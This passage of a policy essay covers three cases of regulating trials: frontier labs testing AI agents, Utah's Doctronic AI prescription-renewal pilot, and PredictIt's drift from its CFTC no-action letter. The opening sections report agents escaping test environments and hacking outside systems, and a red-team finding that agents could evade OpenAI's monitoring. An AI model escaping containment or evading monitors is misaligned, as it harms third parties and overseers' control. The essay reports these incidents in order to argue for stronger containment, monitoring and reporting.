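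California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A successful suit would give other labs a reason to take more care. But a court can act only after the harm, and the state has to prove what a private company should have foreseen.

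By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

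Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. The wording strongly supports them, because Article 2(8) covers "any" testing before a model reaches the market, and a safety evaluation before release is an obvious example.

One reply is that the test became real-world testing once the agents acted on Hugging Face's live systems. This reading fits the Act's purpose better than its text. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to act outside one.

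The Commission could make a better argument from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if all development were exempt, but a lab could answer that it begins only when the model goes on the market. Much may then depend on whether the agents ran on a model OpenAI had already released, or on a closely related one. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the EU should narrow it, because otherwise the Act would not apply to a lab's most capable models during the months when people know least about them.

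### Conditions to replace a user cap

The first condition for internal tests should be containment. Agents that can attack computers should have no route to outside networks, and people outside the testing team should look for one before the test begins. Biology laboratories similarly use stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens.

A regulator can also cap the number of agents that run at once. A lab might begin with ten and move to 1,000 only after containment has held. A short record without escapes is weak evidence that containment works, though. By the rule of three, 30 tests without an escape are still consistent with a 10% chance of escape in each test, and the lab would have to restart the count for a more capable model.

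Containment can fail, so the lab also needs monitoring that can stop a test. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. When METR's testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

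How a lab responds to an alarm matters as much as how many dangerous actions its monitor catches. If 700 agents each take one dangerous action and the monitor catches 99% of them, about seven will get through. If the first alarm stops every agent, far fewer are likely to succeed. A lab should therefore halt the whole test and investigate after any alarm, even though false alarms will sometimes waste an expensive run. OpenAI's idea of tying the first capability limit to whether people can still monitor a model is sensible because a lab can't reliably tell when to halt once monitoring stops working.

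The third condition is prompt reporting. A lab should have to report as soon as an agent leaves its environment, whether or not anyone gets hurt, because other labs can learn with the least harm from an escape that does no damage. California allows 15 days for reporting critical incidents, while New York will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Either period would be too long for a company under attack, so the lab should have to warn any affected outsider immediately. The regulator can keep the technical details confidential until everyone has repaired the weakness.

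Such conditions should apply whenever a lab runs agents above a given level of capability, including in training and in its own daily work, so that a lab gains nothing by skipping safety tests. Labs may object that the conditions would discourage testing. They could if they applied only to safety tests, since a lab that never tests for a dangerous ability would have nothing to contain or report.

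These conditions are weaker than the $500 limit in Iowa, which fixed the most that any trader could lose. Containment and monitoring only make a disaster less likely, and both depend on engineering that failed in 2026 at one of the world's best-funded AI companies. If a model might cause a catastrophe and the lab cannot convince independent testers that its containment would hold, a regulator should not allow the test at any size.

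## Running a trial in stages: AI prescription renewal in Utah

Staged trials are much better suited to prescription renewal than to frontier model testing, because a mistaken renewal usually hurts only one patient and a doctor can check each decision before it takes effect. In January 2026, Utah began such a trial with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39.

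The legal basis is a regulatory mitigation agreement, Utah's form of sandbox contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency responsible for the rules have to sign it. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, ElizaChat's (2024) for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers and Dentacor's (2025) for software that helps diagnose dental conditions. Doctronic's agreement went further because it let an AI system authorise treatment.

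### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the final contract, despite its title. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions. Normally only a licensed clinician can do this, so the Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlawful practice. The Division also promised not to enforce some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients access to their medical records.

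The Division similarly promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or with other clinicians. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance, in its FAQ, that an "accountable practitioner" stands behind every order. An injured patient can still sue the doctor, but in the signed contract the Division gave up its usual means of holding the doctor accountable.

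These promises bind only the Division. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The contract lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, along with contraceptives and a few vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

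### What Doctronic has to do

Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients who the company is, that they are talking to an AI, how their data will be used, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge these disclosures. The company also promised to notify patients about the programme and obtain their consent. But the required disclosures do not include how often the AI makes mistakes or what could go wrong, which patients would need to know to judge the risk.

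Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". This is a weak way to find harm, because a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell Doctronic. The contract provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but only in phase three. The pilot was still in phase one seven months into its 12-month term, so that review could not happen within the original term.

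Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The contract also preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's own terms of service could have removed much of that right. In them, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, but by then patients had been using the system for four months. Michelle Mello, a health policy and law professor at Stanford, had also criticised the contract in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) as unclear about who is responsible for injuries.

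The office has since fixed most of this. According to its FAQ, participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. A regulator that wants patients to be able to sue should read the company's terms of service before patients sign up.

### How a renewal works

The patient opens an account, proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks that the names match, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

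The AI then asks questions a doctor might ask, such as why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and whether it has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a doctor.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

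### Three levels of review

The signed contract divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Who it covers | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

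These numbers set the level of review but do not cap the number of patients, so the contract would not stop Doctronic from serving 100,000 people in phase three.

Sampling would also find rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. It would approve about ten dangerous renewals a month, and doctors checking 5–10% of cases would find one of them every month or two. By then, the patient would probably already have the drug. Patients in phase two would also probably have the drug before the review, and the contract sets no deadline for phase two reviews.

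The original phase gates also lacked pass marks. The contract listed what Doctronic had to measure, including how often doctors agreed with the AI, but the office would have to choose the required figures after seeing the results.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two. That figure is probably a mistake, because the contract requires doctors to review every case in that phase, and state officials described phase two similarly in April 2026.

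MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed contract applied that number to all patients together, but the current terms match the report. According to the office's FAQ, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

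The change is an improvement. Without it, if 2% of requests were for blood thinners, the first 250 would have included only about five, and the AI could then have renewed blood thinners without prior review. If the new groups match the nine classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups have advanced.

But the new rule counts prescriptions, while the signed contract counted patients. A patient with three prescriptions in a group now counts three times, even though those cases have a lot in common. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

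### The first results

In May 2026, the state published data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations to be overcautious.

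Fierce Healthcare called the sample small but gave no number. All the cases came from phase one, which at that time covered 250 patients, so there were probably no more than a few hundred. If there were 200, the percentages would work out roughly like this:

| Result | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 131 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 9 |
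| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 39 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overcautious | 17 |

With a sample this size, the 91% figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95%, so the state should have published the number of cases next to the percentages.

The 97% received the most favourable attention. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quoted it without the 91% and said the review looked "very reasonable". But the figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had objected. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If two doctors each independently rejected 30% of renewals, at least one of them would still accept 91% of renewals.

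The 91% is a fairer figure, but it also leaves out the escalations. In the example, the first doctor would not have renewed 52 of the 200 prescriptions without more information. The AI escalated 39 of these and recommended renewing the other 13, so it missed a quarter of the cases that a doctor would have held back. If only the four cases in which neither doctor agreed with the AI count as misses, the share falls to about 10%. These shares do not depend on the sample size, and they are a better guide to safety than the agreement rate.

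Most of the misses were probably minor. A doctor who asks for a blood test has not concluded that the drug would harm the patient. By about three months after launch, Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to a status report on the state's page about the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. By the rule of three, though, having no reported incidents among so few patients is only weak evidence of safety.

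The overcautious escalations made up about 9% of all requests. The state welcomed the caution in a new system, but Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would shorten the wait for some patients, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would have held back, so a significant change of this kind should restart the count.

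### Why agreement is not safety

In phase one, the doctors judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the AI did not ask the right question, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. This would count as agreement, even if the drug then injured the patient. Finding such errors would require following up with patients.

An agreement rate also gives every case the same weight, even though mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed and mistakenly renewing vitamin E will probably do nothing. An AI that was right about every vitamin but wrong about one blood thinner in 20 could still have a high agreement rate.

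Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations, which is a serious weakness. They knew what the AI had recommended, and people who check a system that is usually right tend to start trusting it. They also worked for a company that needs high agreement between its doctors and the AI to move to the next phase. Because many renewals are close calls, this could affect the results even if every doctor was honest.

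*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, offers a partial defence by reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors disagree about one case in ten, we shouldn't expect an AI to agree with either of them every time. But equal agreement rates do not show that the disagreements are equally dangerous. Two doctors may differ mostly over whether to ask for a routine blood test, while the AI may miss a drug interaction that both would have caught.

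A better test would use outside doctors who had the patient's full medical record but did not know what the AI had recommended. The evaluator could also include invented patients with a hidden reason to refuse the drug and measure how often the AI found it. The invented cases would provide information about dangerous errors without exposing anyone to them.

An outside security test also found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

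The office started an independent evaluation after these first months. In October 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators for its health pilots, and the FAQ states that outside auditors and academic health organisations will review decision logs with patients' identities removed. Neither the announcement nor the FAQ included results for Doctronic. It would have been better to appoint the evaluators before launch, when they could have chosen what data to collect.

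### The medical board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" come before patient safety.

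The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal in phase one. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state denied having any interest in the company's finances. The state invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals, but complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

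The state was right not to suspend phase one. With a doctor approving each renewal, the risk was probably close to that of an ordinary online refill. This argument does not apply to the later phases, which were the board's main concern. Officials did say Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to phase two.

Leaving the board out was harder to defend. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, promised to share results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals. That group could have existed before the first pilot.

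Doctronic responded that it was following the process as designed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. Other groups then supported the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that human review would become occasional as the phases advanced. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internal medicine doctors, related specialists and medical students, wrote that renewals are clinically complex and objected to an AI approving them without a doctor's review.

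Doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescriptions, but they could still be right about the medicine. A stronger objection to their letters is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the letters imply. The office's memorandum of 6 May describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of many drugs, usually for 30 days, without asking a doctor. The AI should therefore be compared with what patients get now, including the cases where they get no renewal at all.

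The possible benefit is large, since researchers have linked about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But most of those deaths have nothing to do with expired prescriptions, and Pavelle attributed only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The state's announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, mentioned improving care and reducing costs. According to its status report, however, the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

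### The dispute over health records

The medical dispute was largely about patient information the AI cannot access. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant may have since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsafe.

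The memorandum considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing would change.

The office chose the middle option. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the office feared that a strict rule would exclude the people who might benefit most. It also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most, and that a doctor was checking every renewal.

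These are reasonable arguments for phase one, but the last no longer applies once a drug group reaches phase two. The office should then reconsider the strict option. The memorandum acknowledged that long-term records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what most of Doctronic's patients need. A strict rule would also exclude fewer people than the office feared, because a patient without a record could still book the free visit.

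The drug list was also less cautious than the memorandum suggested. The office described it as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same document called for current laboratory results before renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. For the first three drugs, it also proposed screening questions about bleeding before every refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

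It recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The office has since removed flecainide and also butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills, which leaves 190 drugs on the list. Utah clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and taken out several other drugs, but flecainide stayed on it until members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. They could do this because the office had published the full list, so publishing the contract made the trial safer.

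### Legion, Nolla and August AI

Utah has since signed agreements with other health companies, and their terms are stricter in several ways.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams |
| Cases a doctor approves first | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
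| Cases a doctor reviews afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Agreement needed to leave the first phase | No figure in the signed contract | Above 98% | At least 95% |

Legion's AI can renew drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement lists the pass mark as over 98% agreement in the first phase and over 99% in the second.

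Legion can have no more than four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If doctors disagreed with its AI 3% of the time, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first gate and almost no chance of passing the second. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first gate whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure. But a strict pass mark puts more pressure on reviewers. A Legion doctor who records a fifth disagreement may hold up the whole company, which makes independent reviewers even more important in this pilot.

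Nolla's pilot is the first Utah pilot to let an AI issue new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the pilot runs until 5 October 2027. The AI can prescribe only approved skin treatments, and it may not treat severe acne, minors, or anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. A lower pass mark makes sense because a poorly chosen acne cream is usually much less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

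ASCO AI in Oncology described one doctor approving each prescription in the first stage, but according to the office's FAQ, two independent doctors must both approve it. If the FAQ is right, Utah has replaced the lenient "either doctor" measure with a stricter one that requires both to agree. If each doctor independently agreed with 91% of prescriptions, both would agree with only 83%.

Nolla's AI must also not have ignored any hard stop, such as a pregnancy. Nolla has to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full review by doctors. Doctronic's original contract had no such automatic stopping rule.

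The Nolla contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also starts its 12 months when customers can first use the product. Doctronic's period began at signature, so it lost more than two months before launch. But Nolla's clause on lawsuits is narrower than Doctronic's, which preserved all legal remedies for anyone harmed. Nolla's preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", under laws that the agreement has not waived. According to the FAQ, patients keep all their traditional remedies, but a court would look at the contract first. The state should return to the broader wording.

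The other new pilots are August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor therapy for women. Neither had begun by 8 October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that the three newest pilots could all eventually provide care without human review.

These pilots raise the same federal question. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the ASCO AI in Oncology article whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah cannot waive FDA review.

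The office may soon have trouble supervising all this. In its slides for the medical board, it asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. If the office approved them all, it would receive about 40 reports a month and have to audit every company. It has begun to share the work. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts under which University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others would test AI tools and report back.

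### The end of the first year

Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026. Its contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's FAQ lists a current limit of two extensions, or three years in total. Under the FAQ, the office decides on any continuation, but there is no mention of whether it granted one. The office should announce its decision and reasons so the public can know whether the pilot continued on its merits.

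Utah is already drafting permanent rules. On 24 November, the office posted a draft law on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides AI systems into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a clinician evaluating the specific result for the specific patient before the result reaches the patient.

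Under these definitions, Doctronic's AI was probably assistive in phase one and would become directive in phase two. All the data published in May came from phase one, so they don't measure how patients fare when the AI acts before a doctor does. Legislators need to know that before they allow the other two classes.

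## How participants outgrow or get round their terms

An exempted activity drifts when it gradually departs from the terms on which a regulator allowed it. The best-documented case is PredictIt, a political prediction market that New Zealand's Victoria University of Wellington opened in 2014 under a no-action letter from CFTC staff. In 2023 the staff accused the university of breaking the letter's terms, and the university replied to every charge. The accusations and the reply are both public.

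### The terms of the 2014 letter

The staff did not number any conditions in 2014. They described what the university had promised and based their decision on those promises. In a later letter to the university, CFTC (2023), they sorted the promises into nine terms:

1. The market would be small and not for profit.
2. It would operate only for academic and research purposes.
3. University faculty would oversee it without separate pay.
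4. It would offer contracts on two subjects, politics and economic indicators.
5. No contract would have more than 5,000 traders, and no trader would invest more than $850 in any contract.
6. Nobody would offer brokerage services or charge commissions.
7. An outside company would check traders' identities.
8. Fees would cover only the identity checks, regulatory compliance and basic running costs.
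9. Any advertising would be limited and would describe the market as unregulated, experimental and academic.

Only the fifth term contains numerical limits, and the staff did not accuse PredictIt of breaking either of them. The whole dispute was about terms that depend on words such as "oversee" and "basic". The lack of an accusation does not prove that PredictIt kept to the numerical limits, though. The university's lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), remarked in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03* that the CFTC does not actively monitor the limit on traders.

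### How the market grew

In its application, Victoria University of Wellington (2014) expected no more than a few thousand traders in any election except a presidential one. Interest rose sharply when Donald Trump entered the 2016 race, and traders deposited $31 million that year. PredictIt had over 15,000 funded accounts in 2015 and over 43,000 in 2019. By August 2022 it had more than 80,000 traders, according to a press release from Aristotle, the American company that ran much of the market for the university.

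This growth did not break the fifth term, because the limit applied to each contract, not to the market as a whole. One contract could hold up to 5,000 × $850, or $4.25 million, and nobody had limited the number of political contracts. The first term required the market to stay small, but the staff never said how small.

The market did produce some research. In 2017 Aristotle's lawyers told the staff that 100 academics had signed up to receive data, and that PredictIt had met 42 data requests in the previous 12 months. Teachers at West Point, the University of California at Berkeley, the University of Virginia and George Mason University were using the market in their courses. The lawyers also listed papers by researchers at Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere.

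This is decent evidence that the data was useful, but weaker evidence that the market operated only for research. None of the listed papers came from Victoria University, which had told the CFTC that it planned to publish research itself. Meeting 42 requests for data also didn't require 43,000 funded accounts, although a larger market probably gives more accurate prices.

### The charges and the replies

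| Charge by CFTC staff | University's reply |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, a for-profit company, ran the market instead of the faculty | The 2014 letter did not limit what a contractor could do, and the university had disclosed Aristotle's role |
| A company owned by the university received $2,000 a month | The money covered the university's costs |
| Fees of 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals seemed far more than a small market needed | Costs had exceeded revenue over the market's history |
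| Many contracts fell outside the agreed subjects | The subjects in the letter were only examples |

In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), Judge Duncan, writing for an appeals court, ruled against the staff's 2022 withdrawal of the letter because of how the staff had acted. The court did not decide whether the charges were true, so the facts that count as proved are mostly those the university admitted.

#### Who ran the market

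The university admitted the facts behind the first charge. Its lawyers wrote that it had become necessary "substantially to outsource platform operations" as the market grew. By April 2021 the faculty had little to do except supervise. Aristotle provided the website and the trading software, settled contracts, watched for abuse, resolved complaints, handled publicity and regulatory compliance, answered academics' requests for data, and helped write the questions that people traded on.

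Whether this broke the letter's terms is still contested. In 2014 the staff had described the same four university employees as both "overseeing" the project and "operating" the market. If a contractor does nearly everything, professors can still be overseeing the market, but they are not operating it. *CFTC's PredictIt Claims Focus on Relationship Between Aristotle and New Zealand University* reports that the staff also cited court statements by Aristotle's lawyers indicating that PredictIt had been a joint venture from the beginning.

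The university's best argument is that the staff had known about Aristotle's role for years. In June 2017 Aristotle's executives and lawyers met the staff to answer 12 written questions about PredictIt's profits, purpose and size. Later that year the university sent the staff a draft letter describing Aristotle's day-to-day work, which it described again in 2019 and 2021.

Reporting a change to a regulator does not give a participant permission to make it. The staff had warned in 2014 that changed facts could void the letter, and they did not amend it in the years that followed. But a participant that reports a change and hears no objection for several years will naturally assume that the change is acceptable. A better exemption would require the regulator to accept or reject each reported change in writing within a fixed time, such as 60 days, although staff would have to spend time reading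 the reports.

In July 2025 CFTC staff amended the letter so that a new non-profit organisation could take over PredictIt and pay Aristotle to run it day to day. This allowed the arrangement the staff had earlier objected to, on condition that a board of academics chose the contracts.

#### The $2,000 a month

The university also admitted the payments, which came to $24,000 a year. Aristotle deducted the money from traders' fees and passed it to Victoria Link, a company the university owned. The university had told the staff about the payments in a 2017 call and in its 2021 letter.

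The 2014 letter barred payment to the professors and the administrator, and the staff did not accuse any of them of taking money. The university's application had also promised that neither the university nor its key personnel would receive "any compensation or other payment" for operating the market, but it allowed fees to cover the university's expected costs. The charge therefore depends on whether the university spent about $2,000 a month on PredictIt. Its lawyers said the figure was an early estimate of those costs and had not risen with inflation. That is plausible for such a small sum, but they included no accounts.

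#### The fees

Suppose a trader deposits $100, buys 200 shares at 50 cents and wins $200. PredictIt takes 10% of the $100 profit, leaving $190, and then 5% of the withdrawal, leaving $180.50. The two fees together take almost a fifth of the profit.

The staff wrote that such fees seemed likely to raise far more than a small market needed, but they gave no figures, so the claim was never proved. They also misquoted the 2014 letter. It allowed fees for "operating costs", which include a contractor's bills, but the staff left out the word "operating".

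According to the university's figures, Aristotle lost over $1 million on PredictIt from 2014 to 2016 and still had a net loss in June 2020. Revenue overtook costs during the 2020 presidential election, but losses after 2020 reversed that. The withdrawal fee mostly covered credit-card charges, which averaged about 4% of deposits. The 10% fee on profits came to less than 1.25% of the value of all trading.

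Aristotle supplied these figures, and a contractor has some freedom in deciding what to count as a cost. A business that loses money may also still be run for profit, since many start-ups lose money for years in the hope of earning it later. In 2019 Aristotle asked the CFTC to write rules for event markets generally, so it evidently saw a future in the business.

How the fees were structured matters more than whether Aristotle made a profit. A contractor that earns a percentage of each winning trade earns more when people trade more, so it has a reason to list popular contracts and push for higher limits. A fixed annual fee would remove that incentive, but the university would have had to find the money in quiet years, when few people trade on politics.

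#### The subjects

The 2014 letter gave three examples of political contracts: who would win a presidential nomination and election, who the vice-presidential nominees would be, and which party would control Congress. The university pointed out that the staff had introduced these examples with the word "include". In its application, the university had also reserved the right to add contracts on other "significant Political Events", as long as they did not concern terrorism, assassination or war.

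PredictIt used this freedom immediately. Of its first 33 contracts, 14 were not about elections. In November 2014 David Van Wagner, the division's chief counsel, told Aristotle's lawyer by email that the examples were "non-exclusive", but that a contract on the number of Ebola cases in the United States seemed unrelated to any "meaningful political question". PredictIt closed the Ebola contract and took Van Wagner's silence about the other 32 as approval, even though he had also told the university to review the letter and make any necessary changes.

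According to the university, the staff then narrowed their interpretation twice without putting it in writing. In 2020 they wanted contracts to relate closely to a particular election, after which PredictIt stopped listing contracts on tweets and the climate. In 2022 they suggested that only US elections might qualify. The staff's 2023 summary of the terms was also narrower than the 2014 letter, referring to "political election outcomes" rather than political events.

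The staff named 17 contracts as out of bounds, including ones on whether the United States would extradite a lion hunter to Zimbabwe, how many tweets Donald Trump would post in a week, and whether North Korea would test a hydrogen bomb. The university replied that 17 was a tiny fraction of the 6,829 markets it had listed. It is 0.25%, but the staff had given the 17 only as examples. On the strictest interpretation, the number of breaches would be much higher, because PredictIt ran markets on Trump's tweets for about three years and listed over 75 questions about the Supreme Court.

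The university defended some contracts better than others. It had a good case for the contract on whether the Supreme Court would legalise same-sex marriage, because Van Wagner had objected only to the Ebola contract when one on another Supreme Court case was already on the site. Its case for the hydrogen bomb contract was weaker, because it had promised not to list contracts relating to war and had to argue that a nuclear test is not directed against any country. It defended the lion-hunter contract by saying that extradition requires government decisions, but that argument would justify a contract on almost anything in the news.

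In the 2025 amendment, the staff finally listed what counts as political, including court decisions outside criminal cases, international agreements not involving war, and declarations by international agencies. At least three of the 17 contracts would fit: those on same-sex marriage, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. The contract on the lion hunter's extradition and three on criminal charges probably would not. By their own later standard, the staff were right about some contracts and wrong about others.

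An AI trial can drift in the same way. An exemption for "routine" legal advice to tenants may begin with late rent and extend to domestic violence or immigration. The regulator should list the permitted topics and require the company to ask before adding another. This would delay some harmless additions. To limit the delay, the regulator could let the company add a topic if it receives no objection within two weeks, provided a mistake would be easy to reverse.

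### Near-duplicate contracts

A cap that applies to each contract becomes looser whenever the operator lists another contract on the same event. PredictIt's market on the 2024 Republican nomination had contracts on 17 possible candidates, according to *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (Edney, 2025), a court filing for Aristotle and several traders. With a limit of $850 per contract, one trader could in principle put $14,450 into that race. One trader in the filing had over $11,000 in open positions across the site, about 13 times the per-contract limit, though he may have kept to the limit in every contract.

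The university's application had proposed a stricter limit of 5,000 traders in any one election, but the staff's letter described the proposal as 5,000 in any one contract. The staff had also spoken to the university by telephone, so the change may have been deliberate. In a race with 17 contracts, it raised the number of places for traders from 5,000 to 85,000, although one trader could fill several of them.

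Near-duplicate markets weaken the cap further. At a meeting in August 2017 about changing the trader limit, Van Wagner raised the problem of "redundant" markets, such as one on whether Hillary Clinton would become president and another on whether a woman would. In the 2016 general election Clinton was the only woman with a realistic chance, so these were almost the same bet. Someone with $850 in each contract would have had $1,700 bet on her victory, and a trader who found one contract full could have joined the other. The meeting ended without a decision.

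Operators are most tempted to list near-duplicate contracts when popular ones fill up, as some had by 2017. These filled up partly because people who had bought a few shares and lost interest still counted towards the cap of 5,000 traders. The university had predicted in 2014 that idle traders would block active ones if the cap was too low. But there is no evidence that PredictIt listed similar contracts to get round the cap. Researchers can also learn from near-duplicates, for example by checking whether traders price two almost identical bets consistently.

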